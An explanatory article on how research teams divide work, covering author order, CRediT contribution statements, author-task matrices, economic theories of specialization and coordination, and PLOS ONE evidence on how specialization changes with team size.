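# Division of Labor and Role Specialization in Scientific Teams

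## How scientific work is divided and how the division is measured

Division of labor in a scientific team is how its members split the work of a research project, including who chooses the question, runs the experiments, analyzes the data, and writes. A task is one kind of activity that a project needs, and a person's role is the set of tasks they regularly perform in a team. The subject has grown as teams have become larger. Most papers in the journal *Ecology* had one author in 1956, and by 2016 the median was four, according to *Last and corresponding authorship practices in ecology*. How far research can be split matters to any field that people hope to expand by giving junior researchers well-defined pieces of work. One example is alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

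*P2Y2 Receptor Controls TLR3‐Induced Chemokine Production in Intestinal Epithelial Cells* (Ouattara, Bahrami and colleagues, 2026) is an ordinary laboratory paper about how cells lining the gut release the signaling proteins that attract immune cells. It has nine authors, all at Université Laval in Quebec. Near the end is a contribution statement, a short paragraph listing which author performed which tasks. According to it, Jean Sévigny had the original idea, secured the funding, supervised and administered the project, and revised the manuscript. Abdoul Karim Ouattara helped plan the study, carried out most of the experiments, analyzed the data and wrote the draft. Fariborz Bahrami contributed to the plan and the experiments. Five more people assisted with some experiments, and Julie Pelletier maintained the animal colony and helped with a few experiments.

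### Task, knowledge and rank

The Laval group divided its work by task. This differs from division by field of knowledge, where a team combines, say, a geneticist and a statistician, though people often confuse the two. The management scholars Haeussler and Sauermann (2016) give two reasons for the distinction in *The Division of Labor in Teams*. One task can draw on several bodies of knowledge, as when the geneticist and the statistician analyze the data together. And a person can know how to do a task and still leave it to someone else, like a lab head who ran experiments for twenty years and no longer does.

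The evidence conflicts on whether interdisciplinary teams divide their tasks more sharply. In the 2016 working paper, Haeussler and Sauermann found less division by task in interdisciplinary projects. A news summary of the version published four years later has the opposite result in its title, *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020).

In a vertical division of labor, a lab head (the senior scientist who leads the group) decides what to do, and other members carry it out. This division often roughly matches the one between conceptual work (choosing the question, designing the study, interpreting results, framing the argument) and technical work (running experiments, writing code, collecting and analyzing data). In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues found that senior authors more often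 did conceptual work and younger ones more often did technical work. But some teams have no single head. In *What author order can (and cannot) tell us*, Lindsay Morton of the publisher PLOS describes teams in which two or more equal partners each act as the senior researcher for one area, such as statistics or coding.

The number of tasks a person performs does not indicate their rank. In *Co-contributorship Network and Division of Labor in Individual Scientific Collaborations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that authors with narrow contributions included both leaders who supervised and helpers with a marginal role in the project.

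### What author order conveys

Before papers included contribution statements, readers had to infer who did what mainly from the order of the names. Biology has a fairly clear convention. The first author performed most of the experiments, the last author heads the laboratory, and technicians, graduate students and others who did less are listed in the middle. The Laval paper follows this convention, with Ouattara first and Sévigny last. Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026), in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, call this a "sentinel" order. Other fields list authors alphabetically, and some teams alphabetize everyone except the first and last authors. In high-energy physics, everyone who takes part in an experiment signs the paper, usually in alphabetical order, and one such paper in 2015 had more than 5,000 authors.

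The middle of an author list is the hardest part to interpret, because a reader who sees only the names cannot tell how the team ordered them. Tscharntke, Hochberg and colleagues (2007) observe in *Author Sequence and Credit for Contributions in Multiauthored Publications* that teams usually order the later positions by contribution, alphabetically or by reverse seniority.

Members of a single field also disagree about what author order means. Most ecologists, but not all, treat last place as a position of emphasis. In a survey of economists, *Perceptions of Scholars in the Field of Economics on Co-Authorship Associations*, 61% had at least one paper on which alphabetical order was meant to show equal contributions, and 54% had at least one on which it was not. Because these shares total 115%, at least 15% of the economists had used alphabetical order in both ways.

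Methods that assign credit by author position can give very different results. *A simple, generalizable method for measuring individual research productivity* compares four schemes for dividing credit for a paper. With five authors, the last author gets about 8% of the credit under one scheme and 21%, 24% or 30% under the others.

Even if everyone agreed on the convention, author order could show only how much each person did. Morton points out that it doesn't show who developed the critical methods, collected the data, ran the analysis, or wrote the first draft. Authors sometimes have to explain these roles in prose. *CDKL1 variants affecting ciliary formation*, a genetics paper with two first authors, includes a note on their order. One was listed first because they had done most of the experimental work. The other, a lab head, had made the zebrafish experiments possible.

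### From author lists to contribution statements

The push for a better way to record contributions came from medicine, where editors worried about who would answer for a paper that turned out to be wrong or fraudulent. Larivière and colleagues cite studies of the biomedical literature in which 18% to 19% of sampled articles had honorary authors, who contributed nothing substantial, and 8% to 11% had ghost authors, who contributed but were not named.

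Medical editors have published rules on authorship since 1988. The 2014 version requires every author to contribute substantially to the design or the data, help draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and accept accountability for the whole work. These rules determine who is listed as an author, but the list doesn't show what each person did.

In 1997 Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed that authors describe what each contributor had done and that editors publish the description. Several biomedical journals adopted the idea within a few years, but journals continued to use their own categories for more than a decade, as Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto (2021) recount in *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*.

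The contribution list used by PLOS, the Public Library of Science, matters most for research on teams because PLOS required authors to state their contributions and published tens of thousands of papers. Its form had five categories and a free-text field for anything else. The earlier study by Larivière and colleagues counted how often authors used each category in 87,002 articles from 2008 to 2013. In the table, an authorship is one author on one paper.

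| PLOS category | Share of articles | Share of authorships |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 98.2% | 45.6% |
| Performed the experiments | 95.2% | 49.3% |
| Contributed reagents, materials or analysis tools | 74.1% | 34.8% |
| Analyzed the data | 98.7% | 50.6% |
| Wrote the paper | 99.4% | 45.5% |
| Other (free text) | 18.3% | 12.6% |

These categories are broad. "Wrote the paper" covers both the person who produced the draft and a colleague who rewrote two paragraphs. The first category combines having the idea with designing the study. In the free-text field, authors entered contributions such as recruiting subjects or finding the grant.

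CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, replaced such house lists with a shared list of 14 entries. It came into general use in 2015, and two American standards bodies made it a formal standard in 2022. PLOS switched to it around 2016, according to *Dissecting the gender divide* (2025). CRediT's designers call each entry a role, but each names a kind of activity, which makes it a task in the sense defined above. The table below paraphrases the definitions in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) and takes its six domains from *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026).

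| Domain | CRediT entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Conceptualization | Ideas; setting the overall goals |
| | Methodology | Designing the methods; creating models |
| Data and coding | Data curation | Cleaning, annotating and maintaining data |
| | Software | Writing and testing code |
| Execution | Formal analysis | Statistical, mathematical or computational analysis |
| | Investigation | Performing experiments; collecting evidence |
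| | Validation | Checking that results replicate |
| | Visualization | Preparing figures and other displays |
| Writing | Original draft | Writing the first version |
| | Review and editing | Commenting on and revising the text |
| Funding and resources | Funding acquisition | Securing the money |
| | Resources | Supplying materials, samples, patients, instruments or computing |
| Coordination | Project administration | Managing the planning and conduct of the work |
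| | Supervision | Oversight, leadership and mentoring |

The CRediT list of contributor roles fits some fields badly. Solen and colleagues asked 21 researchers in data visualization and human-computer interaction to apply it to one of their own recent papers. Several had trouble with "Visualization", which in CRediT means making the figures but in their field is the subject of the research. They also found no entry for designing an interface, and no clear one for recruiting participants. The committee that runs CRediT has since published example tasks for every entry, and it unexpectedly places recruitment under project administration.

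Adoption of CRediT has been fast but uneven. *The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) at ten* extracted CRediT entries from the texts in Dimensions, a large database of publications, and found them in 22.5% of the 2024 publications with searchable full text, or 848,841 items. Reviewers of the study noted that full-text availability may vary by publisher, field and region, so the share among all publications could differ. PLOS requires CRediT and builds it into the submission process, while many other publishers take it only as a sentence at the end of the manuscript, which is harder to collect in bulk. This is why so much of the research on the division of scientific work uses PLOS journals. Bianchini and Coroama's data, for instance, are 117,211 papers from PLOS ONE.

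### The author-task matrix

To compare teams, researchers turn each statement into an author-task matrix, a table with a row for each team member and a column for each task. A cell is 1 if the member performed the task and 0 if not. Haeussler and Sauermann illustrate the matrix with two invented teams, each with five people and four tasks.

| Team A | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Share of tasks |
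|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Member 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Member 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Member 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Share of members | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% | Average 30% |

| Team B | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Member 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
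| Member 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Member 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Member 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Share of members | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | Average 70% |

Each row shows the share of tasks that a member performs. Members with a low share are classed as specialists and those with a high share as generalists, though the cut-offs vary from study to study. Each column shows the share of members who perform a task. This share is low when only one or two people do the task and high when nearly everyone does. The average member of team A performs 30% of the tasks, and the average member of team B performs 70%.

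The average task in team A likewise involves 30% of the members, and in team B 70%. The two averages are equal in any team. For a team with $N$ members and $K$ tasks, let $S$ be the total number of 1s in the table. A member's share is the number of 1s in that member's row divided by $K$. These shares add up to $S/K$, so their average over the $N$ members is $S/(NK)$. A task's share is the number of 1s in its column divided by $N$. These shares add up to $S/N$, so their average over the $K$ tasks is also $S/(NK)$. Both averages equal the fraction of cells that hold a 1, which is 6 of 20 in team A and 14 of 20 in team B. A team therefore cannot have more specialized members on average without also having a smaller share of its members on the average task.

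Teams that divide their work differently can have the same average, however. Suppose one member of a five-person team performs all four tasks and the other four members perform one each. That makes eight 1s out of 20, or 40%. A team in which three people perform two tasks each and two people perform one each also scores 40%, but it has no generalist. To distinguish such teams, researchers have to look at the rows and columns separately.

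They can also ask which tasks the same people tend to perform. In team B, the same four people perform tasks 1, 2 and 4. One of them also performs task 3, as does member 3, who performs no other task. Haeussler and Sauermann measure this overlap with the correlation between the tasks' columns, which is 1.00 for any two of tasks 1, 2 and 4, and −0.61 between each of them and task 3.

A matrix of 1s and 0s doesn't show how much each person did. Eight of the nine authors on the Laval paper had some part in the experiments, so each would get a 1 in that column, even though Ouattara did most of the experiments and Pelletier helped with a few. The matrix also leaves out anyone who worked on the project without becoming an author, and it depends on authors reporting their contributions accurately. Researchers have checked such reports against traces in manuscripts and code.

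### Task overlap

Task overlap measures how much two coauthors duplicate each other's work, which the number of tasks each performed does not show. It is the number of tasks both performed divided by the number at least one of them performed. In team A, member 2 performed task 2 and member 5 performed tasks 2 and 3, so they share one of two tasks and their overlap is 50%. Members 3 and 4 each performed only task 4, so their overlap is 100% even though both are specialists. For a whole team, researchers average the overlap across all pairs of coauthors, a measure that *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) calls role sharing.

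The measured overlap between two authors' roles can depend on whether supporting contributions are counted. *Sperm Attraction by Female Reproductive Fluid in a Fish*, by Glavaschi, Polačik and Reichard, lists contributions using CRediT and marks each as lead, equal or supporting. Glavaschi has eight roles and Reichard has ten. They share six of the twelve roles they cover together, an overlap of 50%. Reichard had only a supporting part in two of the shared roles, formal analysis and visualization. Excluding his contributions to those two roles reduces the overlap to four of twelve, or 33%.

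The length of the list also affects the measured overlap. Polačik has three entries, all among Glavaschi's eight, so their overlap is 37.5%. When the entries are sorted into Bianchini and Coroama's six domains, Glavaschi has four domains and Polačik has three, again all shared, and the overlap doubles to 75%. Comparisons of overlap across studies are therefore meaningful only if the studies used the same list at the same level of detail.

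## What theory predicts about splitting research work

In many research teams, coauthors' tasks overlap by far less than 100%. Economists' explanations for dividing work go back to 1776, when Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* with the division of labor in a pin factory. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on. Smith reported that ten men working this way made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He doubted that an untrained man working alone could make 20, so by his figures dividing the work raised output per person at least 240-fold.

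Smith attributed the gains from dividing labor mainly to practice and to the time saved by not switching between tasks. Both apply in a laboratory. Someone who stains tissue every week ruins fewer slides than someone who does it twice a year, and someone who works on statistical code all day doesn't have to keep remembering where they left off. Haeussler and Sauermann add that becoming able to do a task takes a fixed amount of effort, however often the person then does it. Suppose it takes three months to learn to run a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. A team of five spends 15 months on training if everyone learns, but only three if one member does.

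In the author-task matrix, a team gains more from practice when each member performs few tasks, and saves on fixed costs when few members perform each task. Both gains can arise even when people are equally talented. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), the economists Becker and Murphy assume that all workers start out identical and become different through what they practice.

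### The burden of knowledge

As a field accumulates knowledge, people may have to learn more before they can add to it. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and absorb information at a limited rate. As the amount they must learn grows, they can either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or master a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip design, whereas Federico Faggin did.

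Jones looked for these effects in US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technology categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between patents.

Jones also compared fields, estimating how much earlier knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, and their solo inventors changed fields less often. But the age at first invention barely differed between fields. In 31 of the 36 categories it was about 29, even though teams averaged 2.91 inventors in drugs and 1.41 in amusement devices. Jones's explanation is that people choose their field, and fewer would enter one that demanded much longer training for the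 same income. Total training therefore stays similar across fields, and people in knowledge-heavy fields specialize more narrowly.

Jones's evidence is limited because he found birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. Cheaper communication could also have made teams larger over the same years, though it would not obviously make people start inventing later. Jones also measured the breadth of people's knowledge rather than the number of tasks they performed. Narrow knowledge leads to a narrow role mainly when a task has its own body of technique, as chip design did for Faggin.

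### Coordination cost as the limit

If specialization had only benefits, a team would keep adding members until each performed one tiny task. Smith thought the size of the market prevents this, since a village cannot use 48,000 pins a day. Becker and Murphy think the limit is more often the cost of combining specialists' work. They point out that Smith's England had several pin factories, which could have merged and divided the work more finely but did not. In research, they give the example of a historian who studied only a few years of the past. The historian would know those years better, but would constantly have to consult colleagues who studied the years before and after. They concede that such examples have other explanations. The pin factories, for instance, may have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets.

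In their model, a product requires a large number of tasks, and a team of $n$ members divides them equally. Output per member rises with $n$, because each person concentrates on a smaller set of tasks. The coordination cost per member also rises with $n$, and eventually faster. A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff:

$$y(n) = A\sqrt{n} - cn$$

Here $y$ is net output per member, $A$ is the strength of the gains from specialization, and $c$ is the coordination cost that each member bears for every person on the team. One more member adds about $A/(2\sqrt{n})$ to the gains and $c$ to the costs. Growth pays until these are equal, so the best team size is

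$$n^* = \left(\frac{A}{2c}\right)^2$$

With $A = 10$, the best size is 25 when $c = 1$ and 4 when $c = 2.5$.

| Team size | Net output per member when c = 1 | Net output per member when c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 9 | 21 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | −12.5 |
| 36 | 24 | −30 |

If only ten researchers are available and $c = 1$, the shortage of people limits the team, much as Smith would expect. When $c = 2.5$, the best team has four members, and the other six should work elsewhere. Becker and Murphy assume that knowledge strengthens the gains from specialization, and in this version doubling $A$ quadruples the best team size. This agrees with Jones's prediction of larger teams in fields with more to learn.

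Output per member also changes fairly little near its peak. When $c = 1$, a team of 16 produces 24 per member, only 4% less than a team of 25. Teams of quite different sizes could therefore do about equally well, and finding such teams would be only weak evidence against the theory.

Two of Becker and Murphy's assumptions fit research badly. First, they assume each of a team's $n$ members performs exactly $1/n$ of the tasks with no overlap, so a larger team is automatically more specialized. Real coauthors share tasks, and a team can grow by adding people who all do the same thing. Second, they assume every task depends equally on every other. In a real project, some tasks hardly affect each other and others need daily coordination.

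### What makes work costly to coordinate

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished three patterns of dependence between tasks, which Victor and Blackburn define by how work flows in *Interdependence* (1987). In pooled interdependence, workers contribute separately to the whole and pass nothing to each other, like five assistants who count birds at five sites. In sequential interdependence, one person's output is the next person's input. For example, a technician extracts DNA, a colleague sequences it, and someone else analyzes the sequences. In reciprocal interdependence, the work goes back and forth. For example, an analyst finds an odd pattern in pilot data, the experimenter adds a control condition to check it, and the new data change the analysis.

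Thompson also described three kinds of coordination, which *Reducing Uncertainty* (Kamps and Pólos, 1999) lists as standardization, planning and mutual adjustment. The bird counters need a standard protocol, or one of them will include juveniles and another won't. The DNA team needs a plan for who delivers what and when. The analyst and the experimenter have to keep talking. To limit the effort of coordinating, Thompson expected organizations to put reciprocally dependent positions together in a small local group. Where no work goes back and forth, they would group sequentially dependent positions instead. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) adds that they would group jobs by similarity only when the jobs had neither kind of link.

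Haeussler and Sauermann add a fourth pattern, in which people have to work at the same moment, as when one researcher stimulates a nerve while another adjusts the recording. Victor and Blackburn object that Thompson's scale only ranks the patterns. A lab head can't use it to work out whether three pooled links require more or less coordination than one reciprocal link. It can help a lab head judge which of two tasks will be easier to hand off, but not whether the handoff is worth the effort.

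Most projects contain several of these patterns at once, so a good division puts the strong links inside the pieces and the weak ones between them. Herbert Simon called a system with this structure "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His example is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms still differ. Over several days the rooms affect one another, but one thermometer per room is enough to follow the change. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run only its overall state matters to the others. In a research project with this structure, two groups could work apart for weeks and exchange only summaries.

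Simon also explained why the pieces should stand on their own. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of about 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each, so he loses only a few steps when interrupted. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora (an exact calculation gives about 2,000). In research, a cleaned and documented dataset is a stable subassembly because another person can use it after its maker leaves, unlike a half-finished analysis that exists mostly in one student's head.

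Project leaders can also choose where to divide the work. *Task Partitioning* (von Hippel, 1990) compares two ways for two firms to split the design of an airplane. One firm could design the body and the other the engine, or one could design the front half and the other the back half. The total work is the same. But the shape of the front affects the airflow over the back, so firms that split the plane in half would keep undoing each other's decisions. Von Hippel defines the interdependence of two tasks as the probability that working on one, as specified, will require related problem-solving in the other.

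This probability depends on how much is still undecided. Two interior decorators who each design half of the same room will clash. If they work for a hotel chain with a strict formula, they can divide the room because the design is already settled. Similarly, two technicians can divide an established assay (a standard laboratory test) but may not be able to divide the work of inventing a new one.

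When a team can't change how its work is divided, it can make working across the division easier. Von Hippel quotes a construction industry estimate that having builders advise designers on a $30 million project would cost $50,000 and could save $1 million.

Handoffs also depend on whether people can write down what they know. Haeussler and Sauermann draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't fully put into words. An experienced biologist may see that a cell culture is unhealthy before being able to say what looks wrong. Similarly, an experimenter can easily pass on a data file without conveying a sense that the instrument was behaving strangely that day. Pairs of sequential tasks can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to coordinate, even if work passes between them only once.

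### When a task can be specified in advance

A specified task has its goal, inputs and test of success written down before the work starts. The theories above imply four conditions for specifying a task to be worthwhile.

1. Work elsewhere in the project is unlikely to change the task. Pooled tasks usually meet this condition, sequential tasks meet it once their inputs are settled, and reciprocal tasks seldom do.
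2. The person who assigns the task can write down the knowledge it requires, or the person who receives it already has that knowledge.
3. Someone can test the result on its own, before the rest of the project is finished.
4. Writing the specification, answering questions about it and checking the result cost less than the division of labor saves.

The first condition is harder to meet when a task borders on more tasks. Suppose a task borders on five others, and each has an independent 10% chance of forcing a change in it. The chance that its specification stays unchanged is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If each chance is 2%, this rises to 90%. Von Hippel notes that late changes can make finished work worthless, or lead people to accept a worse design to save it.

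Simon's example of a safe shows why the third condition matters. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief would need only about 500. Ten thieves could also take one dial each, and each would know when to stop, because the click shows that one part of the problem is solved. Without the click, a thief couldn't recognize a correct setting and pass it on to the others.

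Labeling 2,000 microscope images as showing dividing or non-dividing cells can meet all four conditions if there is a written guide and a set of images that an expert has already labeled. "Find out why the treated cells died" doesn't meet them, even though its goal fits in a sentence, because each finding changes what to examine next and no one can list the inputs in advance. Technical work can also fail the conditions. Getting a new instrument to give sensible readings involves hardly any conceptual work, but it may take weeks of back-and-forth with the person who built it.

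A task that no one can specify at the start of a project may become specifiable later. Car companies that repeatedly develop new models can predict from experience where problems will arise, so they can divide much of the work early. For very novel projects, von Hippel recommends dividing the work as the problems become clear. If the group studying the dead cells comes to suspect a particular toxin, measuring its concentration in 40 stored samples becomes a specified task, although someone still has to decide that the toxin is worth measuring.

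### Apprentices who learn every task

The pin factory may be a poor comparison for an academic laboratory. A lab head might have one graduate student collect samples and another analyze them with an instrument, then swap their tasks on the next project, because both are training to lead their own laboratories and need to learn every task. Such a laboratory would divide the work on each project without its students specializing. Haeussler and Sauermann note that some teams aim to train their members as well as to produce papers.

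The objection is strong for practice, because a student who moves on after six months takes most of the accumulated skill along and the next student starts again. It is weaker for switching, since a student with one task at a time still avoids interruptions. The laboratory does have the fixed cost of teaching everyone every task, but a lab head can regard that as part of the students' education rather than as waste. Smith thought that a life spent on a few simple operations left a person ignorant, so such work would be poor training for scientists.

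Large industrial research groups are closer to the pin factory. They can employ people for years in statistics, experimental design, laboratory work or research software. Some of the firms von Hippel interviewed gave all electrical design to one group and all marketing studies to another. So research can support lasting specialists, at least where training future lab heads isn't part of the job. It is less clear whether those firms divided their work well. Von Hippel described them to show that they seemed to pay no explicit attention to how the tasks depended on each other.

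Researchers who use contribution statements to measure how much academic laboratories specialize have to follow people across papers to distinguish specialization from rotation. If they read one paper at a time, a student who only ran experiments on one paper counts as a specialist, even if the same student only analyzed data on the previous one.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

If larger teams allow more specialization, each member should perform a smaller share of the tasks. If members of large teams performed as many different tasks as members of small ones, the extra people would add labor without dividing the work more finely. Becker and Murphy's argument also implies that specialization should usually stop increasing before everyone has a single task, even when more people are available.

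The same person should tend to do tasks that depend on each other, which would appear as a positive correlation between those tasks' columns in the author-task matrix. If people combined tightly linked tasks no more often than unrelated ones, then either the links are easy to manage across people or something else, such as rank, decides who does what. Easier coordination should produce larger and more specialized teams, unless the same tools, such as language models, also make it easier for one person to perform many tasks. Novices should need less direction on tasks that meet the four conditions than on tasks of similar difficulty that don't.

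Conceptual work is harder to predict. Haeussler and Sauermann give two reasons it might stay with a few people as a team grows. It may need a fixed amount of effort, because choosing a question takes about as much thought whether five people or fifty will collect the data. Or it may be hard to split, because the question, design and interpretation depend on each other so closely that dividing them among different people would produce an incoherent study. They also mention that senior members may keep the tasks they prefer and delegate the rest.

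These explanations all predict a short list of names under "conceived and designed the experiments", so counting those names can't distinguish between them. Records of working time could help. If conceptual work needs a fixed amount of effort, the total hours a team spends on it should stay roughly constant as the project grows. If it is hard to split, the hours may increase while the same few people absorb them and everyone else waits for decisions. A trial that deliberately divided the conceptual work would be a more direct test. Dividing it would be unnecessary but mostly harmless if the effort is fixed, but would lead to contradictions and rework if the work is hard to split. The answer affects how far a group can expand by hiring junior researchers, because one lead can direct a growing team only as long as the conceptual work doesn't grow with it.

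## What contribution statements show about team size

If Becker and Murphy are right, people in larger teams perform a smaller share of the tasks, but specialization stops before each person has only one task. Haeussler and Sauermann looked for both effects in the contribution statements of 12,995 papers that PLOS ONE published from February 2007 to September 2011. The papers had 83,727 authors, mostly in biology and medicine, with an average of 6.4 per paper. The sample left out single-author papers. It also left out the 150 papers with more than 20 authors, because very large projects may work differently.

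The statements used PLOS's five categories, and anything in the free-text field counted as a sixth task. Haeussler and Sauermann called authors specialists if they performed at most 20% of the tasks listed on their paper, and generalists if they performed more than 60%. On a paper that lists five tasks, a specialist performed one and a generalist performed four or five. The average author performed 2.5 tasks, or 51% of those listed. About 21% of authors were specialists and almost 30% were generalists.

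### More members, fewer tasks each

In teams of two, the average member performed about 3.5 tasks, or 80% of those listed. In teams of 14 or more, the average was about two tasks, or 43%. The share of specialists rose with team size until teams had about 15 authors, then leveled off near 30% of members. The share of generalists fell until teams had about ten authors, then stayed near 18%.

Some of the drop from 80% to 43% is simple arithmetic. Someone has to perform every task, so two people must average at least 50%, while 14 people can average as little as 20% if each performs one of five tasks. Lu and colleagues allow for this by comparing the number of 1s in the author-task matrix with the smallest and largest numbers possible:

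$$D = \frac{S - M}{NK - M}$$

Here $S$ is the number of 1s, $N$ the number of members and $K$ the number of tasks. $M$ is the larger of $N$ and $K$, which is the fewest 1s needed for every member to have a task and every task to have a member. $D$ is 0 when a team divides its work as finely as it can and 1 when everyone does everything. Of the two invented teams shown earlier, team A scores 0.07 and team B scores 0.60. Haeussler and Sauermann's averages give a $D$ of roughly 0.6 for teams of 2 and 0.3 for teams of 14, so the larger teams divided their work more.

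Lu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 138,787 PLOS articles. They compared each article's matrix of authors and tasks with a random one in which every author had the same chance of performing each task. Relative to the random matrices, the real ones were emptier in larger teams. Teams also differed from one another more than chance would produce, with both a very sharp division of labor and none at all being more common than in the random matrices.

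The rise in specialists could also reflect the number of tasks that papers list. On a paper that lists only four, a person who performs one has done 25% of the tasks, which is too much to count as a specialist. Small teams listed about 4.5 tasks on average and large ones about 5, and this difference alone would produce more specialists in large teams. But the proportion of specialists still rose with team size when Haeussler and Sauermann held the number of listed tasks constant, along with field, funding and country.

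Becker and Murphy's argument predicts this leveling off, since members of large teams kept about two tasks each even though there were enough people for one each. But coordination cost is only one possible reason. Medical journals require authors to help with the text as well as the research, so a technician who did only one task may have been left off the author list or credited with a second. Laboratories that train students also have a reason to give them several tasks.

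In teams of 14, the average task had about six people on it (43% of the team). This fits less well with the idea that teams divide work to save the one-time effort of learning each task. If that effort mattered most, a team would give each task to one person. Either the tasks were too big for one person, learning them took little effort compared with doing them, or the statements credited people who had only helped a little.

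Large teams also had more than one person with a broad role. If 18% of members are generalists, a team of 10 has about two and a team of 20 has three or four. Haeussler and Sauermann suggest that generalists may help a team combine the specialists' work.

### Writers and experimenters

Larger teams concentrated some tasks much more than others. The share of members who wrote the paper fell from 90% in teams of 2 to 32% in teams of 20, while the share who ran experiments fell only from 63% to 51%.

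| Task | Team of 2 | Team of 20 | Increase in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the paper | 90%, or 1.8 people | 32%, or 6.4 people | 3.6 times |
| Performed the experiments | 63%, or 1.3 people | 51%, or 10.2 people | 8.1 times |

In a pair, more people write than run experiments, but in a team of 20, about ten run experiments and about six write. Study design follows the same pattern as writing. Haeussler and Sauermann estimate by regression that going from two authors to three lowers the share who write by about 9 percentage points, the share who design the study by about 8, the share who analyze data by about 5, and the share who run experiments by less than 1. *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* reports that the later version of the study also finds this shift from more writers to more experimenters.

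So for experiments, a bigger team mostly means more people doing the same task. That looks more like several assistants counting birds at several sites than like a pin factory, and it departs from Becker and Murphy's model, in which each new member takes over part of every other member's tasks. However, "performed the experiments" is a broad category. Ten people listed under it may each have specialized in a different assay, and the statement would not show it.

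Teams of 20 had more than three times as many writers as pairs did. This rules out the strictest versions of the fixed-effort and hard-to-split explanations for why relatively few people in large teams do conceptual work. In those versions, the same one or two people would be enough for a team of any size. The head counts are still consistent with looser versions, in which conceptual work grows slowly with the size of a project or splits into a few large pieces but not into many small ones. They are also consistent with senior members keeping the tasks they prefer, which would leave design and writing to a minority of a large team.

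With team size held constant, each additional affiliation on a paper was associated with a share of writers about 1.5 percentage points higher and a share of experimenters about 1.9 points lower. One possible explanation is that each participating laboratory contributes a senior member who helps write the paper. A team of 20 from five laboratories would then have more writers than a team of 20 from one, even if the study required no more thought.

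For a group that wants to grow by hiring junior people, the ratio of writers to experimenters matters more than the number of each. Teams of two had about 1.4 writers for every experimenter, and teams of 20 had about 0.6. Large teams therefore had relatively few people in conceptual roles, though still more than one. The figures compare different teams at one time, so they can't show what would happen if a team of two hired 18 people.

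### Tasks that go together

The theory also predicts that the same person will tend to perform tasks that depend closely on each other. Haeussler and Sauermann tested this by comparing coauthors within each paper, adjusting for the other tasks each person performed and for their seniority, publication record and institution. Those who had helped design the study were 42 percentage points more likely to have helped write the paper than those who had not. For those who had analyzed data, the difference was 24 points.

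Supplying materials was the most separable task. People who did it were less likely to do any other task, especially running experiments. This makes sense if a colleague can send a cell line or a strain of mice once and has little to discuss afterward. Larivière and colleagues found similar groupings in a larger set of PLOS papers, where design, analysis and writing tended to go together. Authors with only one task had most often run experiments or, less often, supplied materials.

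The link between running experiments and analyzing data was surprisingly weak. An author who had done one was only about 8 percentage points more likely to have done the other. Work often goes back and forth between these tasks, so by Thompson's reasoning the same person should usually do both. Perhaps teams manage that exchange between people more easily than his reasoning implies, or perhaps the broad categories hide a stronger link, because "analyzed the data" covers both reading an instrument's output on the day of the experiment and fitting a statistical model months later.

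Strong links don't prove that the difficulty of coordination is the reason either. Haeussler and Sauermann point out that two tasks may go together because they require similar knowledge. Someone who understands the literature well enough to design a study can also write its introduction, even if giving that task to someone else would cause no problems.

### Why the citation results don't show cause

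Haeussler and Sauermann also found that papers from more divided teams had more citations by October 2014, but when they compared teams of the same size, papers from the more divided teams had fewer. A team was more divided if its individual members performed a smaller share of the tasks. A 10-point larger share went with about 2% fewer citations before accounting for team size, and about 1.6% more after.

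Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that most of 100 small teams share their work and most of 100 large teams divide it.

| | Teams that share the work | Average citations | Teams that divide the work | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small teams | 80 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Large teams | 20 | 21 | 80 | 20 |
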